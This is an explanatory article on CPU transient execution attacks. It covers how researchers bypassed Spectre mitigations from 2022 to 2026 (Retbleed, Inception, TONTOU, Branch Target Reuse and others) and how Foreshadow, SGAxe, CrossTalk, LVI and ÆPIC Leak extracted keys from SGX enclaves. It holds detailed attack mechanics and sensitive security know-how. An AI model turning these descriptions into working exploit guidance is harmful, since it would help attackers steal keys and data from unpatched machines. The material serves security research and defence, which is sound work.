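Some machines never received complete protection. In April 2018 Intel abandoned its plans for variant 2 microcode on some older designs, mostly from 2007 to 2011. It said that the fix was impractical on some of them, that little current system software supported them, and that customers mainly used them in closed systems. Owners of these machines could still install an operating system with retpolines and separate page tables. Owners of phones, routers and other devices whose makers had stopped issuing updates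 often had no such option.

### Have attackers used these flaws?

The discoverers wrote on their website that they did not know whether anyone had used Meltdown or Spectre in real attacks. An attack leaves no traces in ordinary logs, and antivirus software has difficulty distinguishing it from normal activity. Such software can recognise a particular attacking program only once someone has identified that program.

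The public evidence of attacks consists mostly of code. By the end of January 2018, the German testing institute AV-TEST had collected 139 suspicious files related to the flaws, but most appeared to be based on the researchers' published demonstrations. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found a more serious example on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files for virus scans. This was a working Spectre exploit that could read the password file on an unpatched Linux machine. It came from a leaked commercial toolkit for testing network defences, called Canvas, so criminals could have obtained a copy. Neither AV-TEST nor Voisin identified a victim.

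Critics argue that the mitigations slowed millions of computers to prevent attacks that hardly anyone carries out. Defenders reply that attacks are rare because the mitigations work. Unpatched devices provide a partial test. If the mitigations were the only obstacle, criminals should have attacked the many machines that lacked them, but no such wave of attacks is known. An attacker who can already run a program on someone's computer usually has easier ways to steal passwords, such as recording what the owner types. However, unpatched devices are often old phones and home computers. The most valuable targets are cloud servers, where strangers run programs side by side, and cloud operators installed the updates quickly. Criminals also have less reason to develop a reliable exploit when most of the valuable targets are immune.

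Whether a mitigation is worth the slowdown depends on the flaw. Meltdown could copy hundreds of kilobytes per second from the kernel without being adapted to a victim program, so leaving it unmitigated on shared servers would have been reckless. Its mitigation slowed kernel-heavy work by about 10% on older chips, and new chips don't need it. Variant 4 is much harder to exploit, and leaving its defence on permanently can reduce a program's speed by a third, so Linux's choice to offer it only on request is sensible. Variants 1 and 2 fall in between. Scientific clusters gain little from protection against them, but browsers and services such as Cloudflare Workers need it because they constantly run code from strangers.

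## How attacks got past the mitigations, 2022 to 2026

By 2021, an up-to-date computer had several defences against Spectre variant 2. Retpolines kept indirect branches away from the predictor that an attacker had trained, restricted speculation stopped programs from steering the kernel's predictions, and a barrier cleared the predictions between processes. Each defence relied on an assumption about the predictor's behaviour that outsiders could not easily check. Every year from 2022 to 2026, researchers found that at least one of these assumptions was false. Processor makers and the Linux developers usually responded by adding another defence, which researchers then examined.

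### Return predictions from the wrong place

A retpoline turns an indirect branch into a return, on the assumption that the core predicts returns only from the return stack buffer. In July 2022, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zurich disclosed Retbleed, which showed that this assumption is false for some Intel and AMD processors. As Oracle explains, some Skylake-type Intel processors predict a return with the indirect-branch predictor once the return stack buffer is empty. A long enough series of returns therefore makes the core use the predictor that retpolines were supposed to avoid. Some AMD processors can mistake any instruction, including a return, for an indirect branch.

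Linux now sends every kernel return on the affected AMD chips through one shared return instruction. At first, the kernel cleaned the predictor's entry for that instruction each time a program called the kernel. On Intel, a later version of the fix counts calls and refills the return stack buffer before it runs out.

The AMD fix assumed that nobody could plant false return addresses after the kernel had cleaned up. Inception, which Wikner, Razavi and Daniël Trujillo disclosed in August 2023, got around this on AMD's Zen to Zen 4 designs. An AMD core uses its predictor before it has decoded the next instruction, so it can predict a branch where the program has, for example, an addition. The core corrects the error within a few cycles, usually too soon for a gadget to leak anything. But if the predicted branch is a call, the core has already put a return address into the return stack buffer,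 and the address stays there after the correction. By repeating this, an attacker could fill several entries with the address of a gadget while the kernel was running.

AMD's next defence, saferet, makes a harmless call immediately before each return, so the newest entry in the buffer is always safe. The kernel could instead have cleared the entire branch predictor every time the processor switched into it, but the discoverers measured a slowdown of 93 to 217% from doing so, depending on the chip.

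### Branch history

Enhanced restricted speculation separates the branch destinations that the predictor learned from ordinary programs from those it learned in the kernel. But the predictor chooses among its stored destinations using the history of recent branches, and this history carried over from the program into the kernel. In 2022, the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam demonstrated Branch History Injection on Intel and Arm processors. The attacker runs a series of branches just before calling the kernel, so that a kernel branch receives a prediction that belongs to a different kernel branch. The attacker has less control than in the original variant 2, because they can choose only among destinations the kernel has already branched to.

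Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU* recounts how the defences against this attack developed. At first the attack seemed impractical on systems that stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs into the kernel. In 2024, a search tool called InSpectre Gadget found suitable gadgets in the kernel's own code, and an exploit built on them read 3.5 KB per second without eBPF. Intel then recommended a short loop that overwrites the branch history on every entry to the kernel. Newer chips have a hardware control that serves the same purpose, and the latest turn it on automatically.

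These mitigations guarded only against training by ordinary programs. Training Solo, which VUSec disclosed in May 2025, showed that attackers could make the kernel's own branches train the predictor. Some versions used classic BPF, a simpler predecessor of eBPF that ordinary programs can still use, for instance to restrict which system calls they can make. The kernel runs these filters after it has cleared the branch history, so the branches in a filter write a new history. Intel recommended clearing the history again after each filter and added an instruction, the indirect branch history fence, that keeps later predictions from depending on earlier history.

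### Barriers, labels and boundaries

The prediction barrier is supposed to clear all predictions for indirect branches, including returns. Wikner (2024) reported in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* that the barrier left some return predictions in place on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove designs, and he used them to attack one process from another. The defence's design was sound in this case, but the microcode implemented it incorrectly, and operating system developers had no reason to suspect that the barrier did less than documented.

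Intel processors label branch predictions to separate the kernel's from those of other code. A core updates its predictor slightly after a program's branch executes. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) found that if the core enters the kernel before the update, the predictor can store the program's training under the kernel's label. Restricted speculation then accepts that training as the kernel's own.

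VMScape, also from ETH Zurich, exploited a gap in the defences between a virtual machine and its host. On a cloud server, an ordinary program, often QEMU, helps the hypervisor's kernel by imitating disks and other devices for the virtual machine. Operating systems had protected the host's kernel from a malicious virtual machine, but QEMU could still follow predictions that the virtual machine had trained. According to Semiconductor Engineering (2025), the researchers read arbitrary memory from an unmodified QEMU process, including disk encryption keys.

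The table gives the fastest leak researchers reported for each attack and the slowdown they measured from a fix. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | Year | Affected designs | Leak per second | Slowdown from a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed | 2022 | Intel Skylake and relatives; AMD Zen to Zen 2 | 219 bytes (Intel), 3.9 KB (AMD) | 39% (Intel), 14% (AMD) |
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Intel and Arm | 3.5 KB (2024 version, Intel) | – |
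| Inception | 2023 | AMD Zen to Zen 4 | 39 bytes | 93–217% if the kernel clears the whole predictor |
| Incomplete barrier | 2024 | Intel Golden Cove and Raptor Cove | – | – |
| Training Solo | 2025 | Intel | 17 KB | – |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2025 | Intel | 5.6 KB | up to 2.7% |
| VMScape | 2025 | AMD Zen to Zen 5; Intel Coffee Lake | 32 bytes | minimal in common uses |

The slowdown from each fix depends mainly on how often it has to be applied. Retbleed's fixes apply to every return or every kernel entry, while VMScape's is needed only when the kernel is about to run QEMU after a virtual machine has run.

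### TONTOU: a gap after the cleaning

In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented TONTOU, an attack on a step that most of these defences share. The defences clean or isolate a predictor, either once when the core enters the kernel or just before each protected branch, which Trujillo and Yan call neutralisation. Some time always passes between neutralisation and the branch that uses the prediction, and the defence works only if nothing under the attacker's influence changes the predictor in that time. TONTOU stands for "time of neutralisation to time of use", adapted from the name of an old type of software bug in which a program checks something, such as a file's permissions, and an attacker changes it before the program uses it.

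Trujillo and Yan used interrupts to exploit the gap. An interrupt makes the core stop its current work, run a short kernel routine called a handler, and then resume. Keyboards, network cards and timers cause interrupts constantly, and the handler can run at almost any point in the kernel's work. The handler's branches update the predictor like any others. Engineers had assumed that interrupts could at most add noise to an attack, because the handler contains none of the attacker's code. An ordinary Linux program can set a timer to go off after a chosen number of nanoseconds, which gives it considerable influence over when the handler runs.

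The timing is never exact, because the timer measures real time while the core's speed varies. In a first experiment, the researchers tried to make an interrupt arrive at any point during a very short system call. With the best settings, they succeeded in 97% of attempts on AMD's Zen 2 and 99% on Zen 4, but only 45% on Intel's Arrow Lake and 11% on Cascade Lake Refresh.

AMD's saferet leaves attackers a much shorter gap. It cleans the return stack buffer directly before each return, and only two instructions, six bytes of code on Zen 2, run between the cleaning and the prediction. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* puts this gap at tens of nanoseconds. The researchers lengthened it by pushing those two instructions out of the faster caches, so the core had to wait for them. In the system calls they tried on Zen 2, an interrupt then landed in the gap in 5 to 12% of attempts.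 In only about 2% of attempts, an interrupt landed there while the registers also held values the attacker had chosen, which a gadget needs to read a chosen address.

An interrupt alone would not have been enough, because the handler leaves behind return addresses that point to harmless places. Trujillo and Yan therefore used Inception inside the handler. Saferet had stopped Inception because it seemed to leave no time for the attack. In the new attack, the interrupt arrives after Saferet puts a safe address at the top of the return stack buffer. Inception's imaginary calls then replace that address with a gadget's, and when the handler finishes, the kernel's return transiently goes to the gadget.

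### What TONTOU could read

The full attack ran on a Zen 2 desktop chip with 16 GB of memory, a current Linux kernel and all the default mitigations. It first had to find the kernel's random location in memory, which took a median of about nine minutes and succeeded in all ten attempts. It then used all eight cores to read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second, and 91.97% of the bytes were correct.

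That error rate matters more than the speed. Reading a 256-bit (32-byte) key would take about six seconds. If errors occurred independently, a single reading would get all 32 bytes right only about 7% of the time (0.9197³²), so an attacker would have to read the key several times and compare the results.

Trujillo and Yan also searched for the file in which Linux keeps the hash of the administrator's password, a scrambled form from which an attacker can try to guess the password offline. To shorten the search, their program first took up and marked more than 10 GB of the machine's memory so that it could skip those areas. It found the file in five of ten attempts, which lasted 18 minutes on average.

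On Zen 4, the same test produced no wrong predictions. Inception corrupts the return stack buffer there too, but leaves intact the newest entry, which saferet's return uses. Google engineers later found conditions under which Inception can overwrite the entire buffer on Zen 3 and Zen 4, so the Zen 4 result probably won't hold. Trujillo and Yan did not build such an attack.

Their results on Intel are weaker. The handler goes through a similar series of branches each time, so after an interrupt the branch history can be much the same at two different places in the kernel. The predictor then confuses the branches at those places. This produced wrong predictions in 0.037% of attempts on Cascade Lake Refresh, despite the cleaning loop, and in 0.22% on Arrow Lake, despite the hardware control. But the researchers had added both branches and the gadget to the kernel, and had lengthened the gap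 by copying 8,192 bytes of memory in it. They did not leak data from an unmodified Intel system. To do that, an attacker would also need a gadget at a place where the kernel legitimately branches, and control over the right registers. Researchers found such combinations in Linux for the earlier attacks on branch history, so this obstacle is not insurmountable.

The Arrow Lake result was a surprise because previous research had found that Intel's hardware control switched off all history-based prediction in the kernel, which would have made the attack impossible. Trujillo and Yan repeated the test on Raptor Lake, an older chip with the same control, and saw no wrong predictions. They suspect that Arrow Lake implements the control in a newer way that still permits some history-based predictions. To study how the predictor confused the two branches, they made the history identical after every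 interrupt. The branches then had to match in ten bits of their addresses, which agrees with the map of Intel's predictor that Li, Yavarzadeh and Tullsen worked out by experiment in *Indirector* (2024).

Repairing the gap is easier on AMD than on Intel. On AMD, the kernel can clean the return stack buffer once more as the handler finishes. On Intel, running the cleaning loop again at that point could help the attacker, because the attack works with any history that is the same each time, and the loop produces one. The new history fence should work, but only recent chips have it. Blocking interrupts whenever the kernel is running would make a computer unresponsive. Trujillo and Yan did not measure how much any of these repairs would slow a system.

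### Is it a flaw? AMD, Intel and Arm disagree

Trujillo and Yan reported their findings to AMD and Intel on February 5, 2026, and to Arm on April 21. AMD and Intel confirmed the behaviour but drew different conclusions. AMD planned a kernel change, and MIT News reported in August that the patch was available through normal system updates.

Intel paid the researchers a discretionary reward but told them no mitigation was required, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". It also said its existing guidance covered such attacks. Arm called the attack a form of "passive leakage", in which the attacker relies on what the handler does anyway, and said it does not actively protect against such leakage.

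Intel has a point, since nobody has shown a complete attack on its chips. Its reference to existing guidance is less convincing. Trujillo and Yan observe that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default settings, which largely follow it, don't stop the attack. Arm's position is hard to assess because the researchers tested no Arm processors. It distinguishes attacks by their method, though, and a chip's owner presumably cares more about whether data can leak.

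The disagreement is possible because no architecture specifies what a wrong prediction is allowed to reveal. Each chipmaker decides which leaks to treat as defects, which to leave to software developers and which to tolerate. Intel and Arm had taken much the same position on Spectre itself in 2018.

### Branch Target Reuse: predictions for code that no longer exists

VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse on September 29, 2026. The attack targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions while it runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for BPF filters. A just-in-time compiler regularly discards code it no longer needs and reuses the memory for new code.

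When that happens, the processor makes sure it executes the new instructions and not the old ones. But as VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) explains, it does not necessarily delete the branch predictor's entries for the old code. The next time the program branches to that area, the core may predict that execution will start where the old code began, which may now be in the middle of the new code. The core may then skip a safety step at the start of the new code, or start in the middle of an instruction, where the remaining bytes have a different meaning. Designers had assumed that old predictions would at worst waste a few cycles.

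VUSec investigated three compilers and had the most success with the one in the Linux kernel. An ordinary program can install a BPF filter, remove it, and install another that ends up in the same place in memory. The second filter passes all the kernel's checks because its numbers contain a gadget only when the core starts reading them at the wrong point. VUSec used this method to read arbitrary memory at 8 bytes per second on recent Intel processors, despite all the mitigations that were enabled. Linux has an optional setting that disguises the numbers in filters, but VUSec bypassed it by hiding the gadget in jump distances.

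At 8 bytes per second, copying 8 GB of memory would take more than 30 years, compared with a few hours for Meltdown. VUSec's exploit avoided this by reading only a small part of memory. The kernel keeps a linked list of running programs, in which each entry contains the address of the next, and the exploit followed this list to the program that had just loaded the administrator's password hash. According to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026), this took three to five minutes on a standard installation of Ubuntu 24.04.

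The other two compilers gave partial results:

- In Firefox's engine, old predictions survived on Intel chips while the engine replaced the code, and VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second. A usable attack from a web page would need more work. Firefox has not yet fully introduced site isolation, so another site's data may be in the same process.
- GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in many languages, has a strict mode that masks every memory access to keep untrusted code within its own area. VUSec made the core jump past the mask, but GraalVM's routine housekeeping wiped the predictions before the researchers could use them.

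The published exploits and leak rates are for Intel, although Kovacs lists AMD and Arm processors as affected too.

The hardware makers told VUSec that software should use the prediction barrier that processors already provide. Linux now does this on x86. The kernel issues the barrier on every core before a new filter occupies memory that an older one used, and it tries to avoid such reuse. OSV's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, notes that the kernel skips the barrier if it already reaches these filters through a retpoline. Oracle randomized the location of GraalVM's compiled code, while Mozilla regards site isolation as the main defense for Firefox.

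The Linux developers also documented an assumption behind their fix. The fix does not cover very large blocks of code, which is safe as long as the filters that ordinary users can install remain small. OSV's *CVE-2026-64508* records that the kernel prints a warning if this assumption fails while the protection is active. Few earlier defences had a comparable check.

As with KAISER in 2017, the fix was public before the flaw. It entered Linux in early July 2026, and on July 29 the Intel engineer Pawan Gupta told the companies that distribute Linux about versions for older kernels. *Backports available* (Gupta, 2026) described the change as hardening against speculative attacks that use BPF, which was accurate but did not explain the new attack. This left two months in which anyone who studied the patch could work out the attack, though most people with a reason to install the patch could also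 do so in that time.

### Can the defences fail together?

Trujillo and Yan argue that one way of interfering could defeat several defences at once, because the defences share a weakness. Retpolines, saferet, the cleaning loop and the hardware controls come from different companies, protect different parts of the predictor and act at different times, but they all leave a gap between neutralising the predictor and using it, and assume that an attacker can't interfere in that gap. The experiments partly support this argument, since the same timed interrupt caused wrong predictions despite one AMD defence and two Intel defences. The researchers think retpolines may also be vulnerable in theory, although an attacker would have little control over the resulting prediction.

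The assumption also explains some earlier attacks. Trujillo and Yan now count Inception as the same type of attack, because it poisoned the return stack buffer after the kernel had cleaned it, and they say the same of the Training Solo attacks that used filters. Other bypasses had different causes. Faulty microcode caused the incomplete barrier, VMScape crossed a boundary where the defence was missing, and Branch Target Reuse exploited predictions that nobody had tried to clean. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many bypasses more broadly to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions.

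It is unclear whether bypasses are becoming slower and narrower. The two exploits of 2026 read 5.47 and 8 bytes per second, whereas the first variant 2 attack on a hypervisor read 1,809. But in 2025, Training Solo and Branch Privilege Injection read thousands of bytes per second, more than any variant 2 attack in 2018. The two slow results in 2026 could simply reflect the gadgets and techniques those researchers used. Even 8 bytes per second is enough for an attacker who knows where to look, as the search for the password hash showed.

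There is better evidence that attacks have become narrower. TONTOU read data on Zen 2 but failed on Zen 4, and Arrow Lake mispredicted where Raptor Lake did not. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) found that processors differ in how they handle competition for predictor space, which gives each design its own weaknesses. Horn's 2018 exploit was also tied to a single kernel release, but the underlying technique worked on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Attackers now have to find a suitable combination of predictor behaviour, gadget and timing for each design.

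A shared assumption therefore seems more likely to produce a series of related attacks than one exploit that works everywhere. This is somewhat reassuring for the owner of a single computer, but less so for anyone facing an opponent with time and money. Once Trujillo and Yan identified the gap, other researchers knew where to look on every chip that relies on neutralisation, and tools such as Lyu and colleagues' AI agents make that search easier. For the same reason, two defences with the same gap should not count as independent layers of protection.

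A defence without a gap would have to remove the prediction itself. Newer AMD processors partly do this by not predicting indirect jumps and calls in the kernel, but they still predict returns. Older AMD processors also predict returns, and on them retpolines turn the kernel's indirect jumps and calls into returns. Trujillo and Yan therefore attacked returns on both of their AMD machines.

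## How secure enclaves fared against transient execution attacks

Separate page tables and prediction barriers depend on the operating system, so they do not protect against an attacker who controls it. A film studio may want to keep its decryption keys from the owner of the PC that plays the film, and a bank may want to keep its data from the company that rents it a server. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced with the Skylake processors in 2015, offered secure enclaves for both purposes.

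### What SGX promised

An SGX enclave occupies part of an ordinary program's memory. Other software can start the enclave's code only at a few fixed entry points. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) quotes Intel's documentation as stating that "enclave memory cannot be read or written from outside the enclave", even by the kernel or the hypervisor. If outside software tries to read it, the processor returns 255 for every byte. The processor also encrypts enclave data on its way to main memory, to protect it from anyone who probes the wires, but the data is unencrypted in the processor's own caches.

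An enclave can save data to disk by sealing it. The processor derives a sealing key from a secret built into the chip and from the identity of the enclave or its developer, and the enclave encrypts the data with that key.

Attestation starts as the enclave loads, when the processor computes a hash of its initial code and data, a short fingerprint that changes if they do. Intel's quoting enclave then signs the hash with the machine's attestation key. To check the enclave remotely, a user sends the signed statement, called a quote, to Intel's attestation service, which verifies it.

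The attestation key is stored sealed on the machine's disk, and the quoting enclave unseals it when it needs to sign. Intel handled these steps in enclaves because the rules were too complex to build into circuits. The quoting enclave, which attested to all the others, therefore had only the same protection as they did.

### An attacker who controls the machine

An SGX enclave runs on an ordinary core and shares caches, branch predictors and internal buffers with other software. SGX did not protect against side channels, so developers had to avoid them in their own code.

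The operating system still manages the enclave's page tables and decides when and where the enclave runs. An attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction, make any of its memory reads fail, or run a spying program on the other hardware thread of the same core. The attacker can therefore choose the moment to attack and repeat it, whereas much of the difficulty in an ordinary attack on a cloud server is catching the victim at the right moment.

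### Foreshadow

At first, Meltdown seemed unable to read enclave memory, because trying to read it causes no exception for the attack to exploit. The processor returns 255 instead of the data, so the instructions that follow also receive that value.

Two teams independently found a way around this and reported it to Intel in January 2018. Their attack, Foreshadow, exploits the order of the processor's checks. The processor substitutes 255 only after the ordinary page-table check succeeds. If that check fails, the processor raises an exception instead. The attacker can easily make the check fail, because the program that contains the enclave can withdraw access to its own pages.

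Withdrawing access clears a bit that marks the page as present. The processor should then ignore the rest of the page-table entry. Vulnerable chips instead transiently used the physical address still in the entry to look for the data in the L1 cache. If the data was there, they passed it unencrypted to the waiting instructions, and from that point the attack works like Meltdown.

Foreshadow can read only what is in L1, which typically holds 32 KB, but a malicious operating system can put the data there. SGX has little protected memory, so it relies on the operating system to move enclave pages out in encrypted form and bring them back later. The instruction that brings a page back decrypts all 4,096 bytes and leaves them in L1. An attacker can therefore read the entire enclave page by page without running any of its code. The attacker can also read the enclave's registers, because the processor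 saves them in enclave memory at every interrupt.

The *Foreshadow* (2018) attack doesn't need a bug or a gadget in the enclave's code. Its website lists all SGX-capable Core processors of the time (the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations) as affected, but not Intel's small Atom chips.

While investigating the report, Intel discovered that the same flaw also let ordinary programs read kernel data and let virtual machines read each other's data. Kernel page-table isolation did not prevent this because it removes the secret's virtual address, while Foreshadow uses physical addresses and requires only that the secret be in the L1 cache.

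### Why one stolen key endangered the whole system

Van Bulck and colleagues used Foreshadow against Intel's quoting enclave. They extracted its sealing key, used it to unseal the attestation key, and signed quotes for enclaves that did not exist. Intel's attestation service accepted the quotes.

With such a key, an attacker can run a program on an unprotected machine and present it as a genuine enclave. Someone who trusts the forged quote might send the program the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker can also intercept traffic between a real enclave and its users, or invent the results of a computation. The attacker can do all this without breaking into the real enclave or knowing how it works.

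SGX's privacy protection made the theft more serious. Intel did not want websites to recognise a particular computer by its attestations, so it used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each chip has its own private key, but a signature shows only that some genuine member of the group made it. A company that receives thousands of quotes from one chip cannot tell that they share a source, as it could with ordinary signatures, so it does not know to block that chip. A single stolen key can therefore support any number of fake enclaves until Intel revokes it.

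### SgxPectre

Spectre worked against enclaves too. In *SGXPECTRE Attacks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Ohio State University trained the branch predictor outside an enclave, then entered the enclave and made its code jump transiently to a gadget. This worked because enclaves and ordinary programs shared the predictor.

The attack needed a gadget inside the enclave. This requirement was easy to meet because most enclaves contain one of a few standard support libraries, and the team found suitable gadgets in Intel's library and in two popular alternatives, Rust-SGX and Graphene-SGX. They stole sealing and attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave.

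To redirect a return, they first emptied the return stack buffer, as Retbleed's discoverers did four years later to defeat retpolines in the kernel.

Chen and colleagues found that Intel's new microcode for restricted speculation stopped their attack by clearing the prediction history at the enclave's boundary.

### SGAxe: data that returned after the cleaning

By 2020, Intel's microcode cleared the L1 cache and the internal buffers whenever the processor left an enclave. Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues showed in *CacheOut and SGAxe* that this was not enough. When new data displaces a line from L1, the old line can pass through a line fill buffer on its way out. After the buffers are cleared, an attacker can fill part of L1 with other data to push the victim's line into a buffer, then read it there as in the earlier MDS attacks.

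The ZombieLoad researchers had already noticed that about 0.1 bytes per second still leaked after clearing the buffers. The new attack, CacheOut, leaked 2.85 KB per second, almost 30,000 times as much, and let the attacker choose which data to push out.

SGAxe, the version of the CacheOut attack aimed at enclaves, extracted attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. According to the team's website, *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020), most affected processors date from before the end of 2018. AMD's chips were not affected.

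The researchers demonstrated the problem with group signatures by running a Twitter bot that signed quotes for anyone who asked. It signed more than 100 within two hours. They set the developer's identity to a fixed value in each quote so that nobody could impersonate a real product. Intel's service kept trusting the key for a month after the paper came out.

They also described what a stolen key could do to the messaging app Signal. Signal let users back up their contacts under a PIN, often of only four digits. An enclave on Signal's servers held a random value that was also needed for decryption, and it limited the number of guesses at the PIN. Signal kept copies of these values on several machines, which used attestation to recognise each other. An attacker inside Signal's network could present a fake enclave as one of these machines, obtain the values, and then try all 10,000 four-digit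 PINs. The researchers did not carry out this attack, and nobody outside Signal's network could have done so.

### CrossTalk: a leak between cores

CrossTalk, made public in June 2020 together with SGAxe, worked from a different core than the enclave's, so keeping the attacker off the enclave's core, one possible precaution, did not stop it. In *CROSSTALK*, Ragab, Milburn and colleagues found a small buffer that all the cores on many Intel chips share. Certain instructions use it to fetch data from elsewhere on the chip, including numbers from the hardware random number generator. The data stays in the buffer afterwards, and an attacker on another core can read it with an MDS attack.

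Random numbers matter because a common type of digital signature, ECDSA, needs a fresh one each time. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If z is derived from a hash of the message, p is the private key and k is the random number, then

s = (z + rp) / k, and therefore p = (sk − z) / r.

Real signatures use arithmetic with remainders, but ordinary arithmetic is enough to show the problem. Suppose z = 4, r = 3, p = 7 and k = 5. Then s = (4 + 21) / 5 = 5. Anyone who has the message and signature knows z, r and s. If they also learn that k = 5, they can calculate the private key, p = (25 − 4) / 3 = 7.

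Ragab and colleagues attacked a simple enclave that they had written using Intel's standard library. They interrupted the enclave to slow it down and collected its random numbers from another core. They recovered the private key after a single signature in 92 of 100 attempts. Libraries such as OpenSSL, which also mix the private key into the nonce k, resist this version of the attack.

The vulnerable chips tested were desktop, laptop and small-server models from 2015 to 2019. The larger Xeon Scalable server chips were not vulnerable, but they didn't support SGX at the time, so cloud companies that offered SGX used the smaller, vulnerable chips.

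Intel's fix locks the memory bus until the shared buffer is clean. On one desktop chip, this increased the time to fetch a random number from 433 cycles to 5,212. Intel applied the fix to only three instructions because locking the bus slows the whole system. VUSec's *CROSSTalk* warns that the output of other instructions can still leak. VUSec first reported a leak from this buffer in September 2018, 21 months before publication, but did not demonstrate the theft of random numbers until July 2019.

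### Load value injection

The attacks described so far read data that the processor should have withheld. Load value injection (LVI), published in March 2020, instead feeds false data to the victim. Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues call it a "reverse Meltdown" in *LVI*.

An attacker can exploit an enclave that reads an address from its memory and then uses the data at that address. The attacker leaves a different address in one of the core's buffers and makes the enclave's first read fail. The core may briefly supply the attacker's address instead, so the enclave's next instructions fetch a secret from there and leave a trace of it in the cache. Clearing the buffers when the enclave exits doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens while the enclave is still running.

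In principle the same thing can happen to any program, but the attacker has to make the victim's own read fail. This is easy against SGX, where the attacker may control the page tables, and much harder elsewhere. The team extracted full AES encryption keys from an enclave.

Newer Intel chips have a hardware fix for Meltdown that passes on zero in place of the forbidden value. Van Bulck and colleagues found that these chips remained partly vulnerable to LVI, because a victim program can use the zero as if it were a real address or key.

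A complete software defence has to put a fence after nearly every read from memory and replace the ordinary return instruction, which reads its destination from memory. Prototypes of this defence made enclaves 2 to 19 times slower. Intel provided tools for compiling enclaves with these fences. For other software, Intel and Microsoft both preferred to patch dangerous places by hand if any were found.

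On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) announced another flaw of this type, "Load Value Injection Zero Data", which its employees had found in several families, including 10th- and 11th-generation Core and third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Intel rated it medium severity and issued microcode. The attacker must already have high privileges, which makes enclaves a plausible target, but the advisory does not mention SGX.

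### ÆPIC Leak

ÆPIC Leak, published in August 2022, exposed data directly, without transient execution or a side channel. Each core has an interrupt controller whose settings software can read as if they were memory. Each setting takes up the first 4 bytes of a 16-byte block. Intel told programmers not to read the other 12 bytes, and on most chips they held nothing useful. In the Sunny Cove core design, reading them returned old data from a queue between the L2 and L3 caches. *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a common software bug in which a program hands out memory without first erasing it.

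Only privileged software can read these settings, and hypervisors typically don't expose them to virtual machines, so the flaw mainly threatened enclaves. The researchers repeatedly moved enclave pages out of protected memory and back, which forced the pages' contents through the queue. They read 334.8 bytes per second with a success rate of 92.2%, and obtained AES and RSA keys as well as SGX's sealing and attestation keys.

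Intel announced in January 2022 that it was removing SGX from the affected consumer generations, but kept it in servers. The table compares the six attacks.

| Attack | Published | What it took from enclaves | Affected Intel processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SgxPectre | 2018 | Sealing and attestation keys | SGX chips without the 2018 microcode |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | All memory, sealing and attestation keys | Skylake and Kaby Lake |
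| LVI | 2020 | AES keys | SGX chips, including some with Meltdown fixes |
| SGAxe | 2020 | Attestation keys | Mostly chips from before the end of 2018 |
| CrossTalk | 2020 | Random numbers, and from them a signing key | Many desktop, laptop and small-server chips, 2015–2019 |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | AES, RSA, sealing and attestation keys | Ice Lake, Alder Lake, third-generation Xeon Scalable |

### New keys for old chips

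Intel had planned for such failures. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, December 2016) discussed how to restore trust after a vulnerability. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software that SGX's security depends on.

Recovery relies on a security version number, which Intel raises when new microcode fixes a vulnerability. The processor derives its keys partly from this number. A processor at version 4 can derive the keys for versions 1 to 4, so an enclave can still open data that it sealed before the update. An attacker who goes back to the version 3 microcode gets only the old keys, because a processor at version 3 cannot derive a version 4 key.

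After the update, the machine obtains a new attestation key. Intel's service reports any quote from the old version as out of date, and each company that relies on SGX decides whether to accept it. A thief who holds the old key can still sign quotes, but they no longer appear to come from an up-to-date machine.

This mechanism repairs the keys but does nothing for secrets that have already leaked. It also depends on companies refusing outdated machines, because an attacker who owns the computer has no reason to update it and can leave it vulnerable for years.

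### How slowly services recovered

The microcode for SGX normally arrives in a BIOS update, which each manufacturer has to prepare for its own machines. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website of the SGX.Fail research project on SGX updates, reports that manufacturers took almost two months on average to issue BIOS updates for six major vulnerabilities. In *SGX.Fail*, a talk on the project, Genkin and Garman gave a range of 37 to 329 days after disclosure. Owners then had to install the update and restart their machines.

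Intel's service therefore delayed refusing vulnerable machines to give everyone time to update. Researchers had reported ÆPIC Leak to Intel in December 2021, and it became public on August 9, 2022. Intel planned to complete the recovery by March 7, 2023, seven months after the disclosure. After the SGX.Fail team intervened, Intel moved the date to November 29, 2022 for some machines, but to January 2023 for popular SGX servers and desktops. In the meantime, the service continued to rate vulnerable machines as trusted.

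The delay was particularly damaging for Secret Network, a blockchain offering private transactions. Every participating machine held the same master key in its enclave. Anyone could join for less than a dollar, and the network's check accepted inexpensive PCs with the ÆPIC flaw. The researchers registered such a PC, received the sealed master key and extracted it. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began.

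Secret Network stopped new registrations on October 4, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem but 56 days after the flaw became public. Its developers estimated that 4% of the machines already registered were potentially vulnerable. An attacker who had joined before registrations stopped could keep the sealed key and extract it later, so no update can guarantee the privacy of the old transactions. The flaw did not let anyone forge transactions, and users' funds were generally safe.

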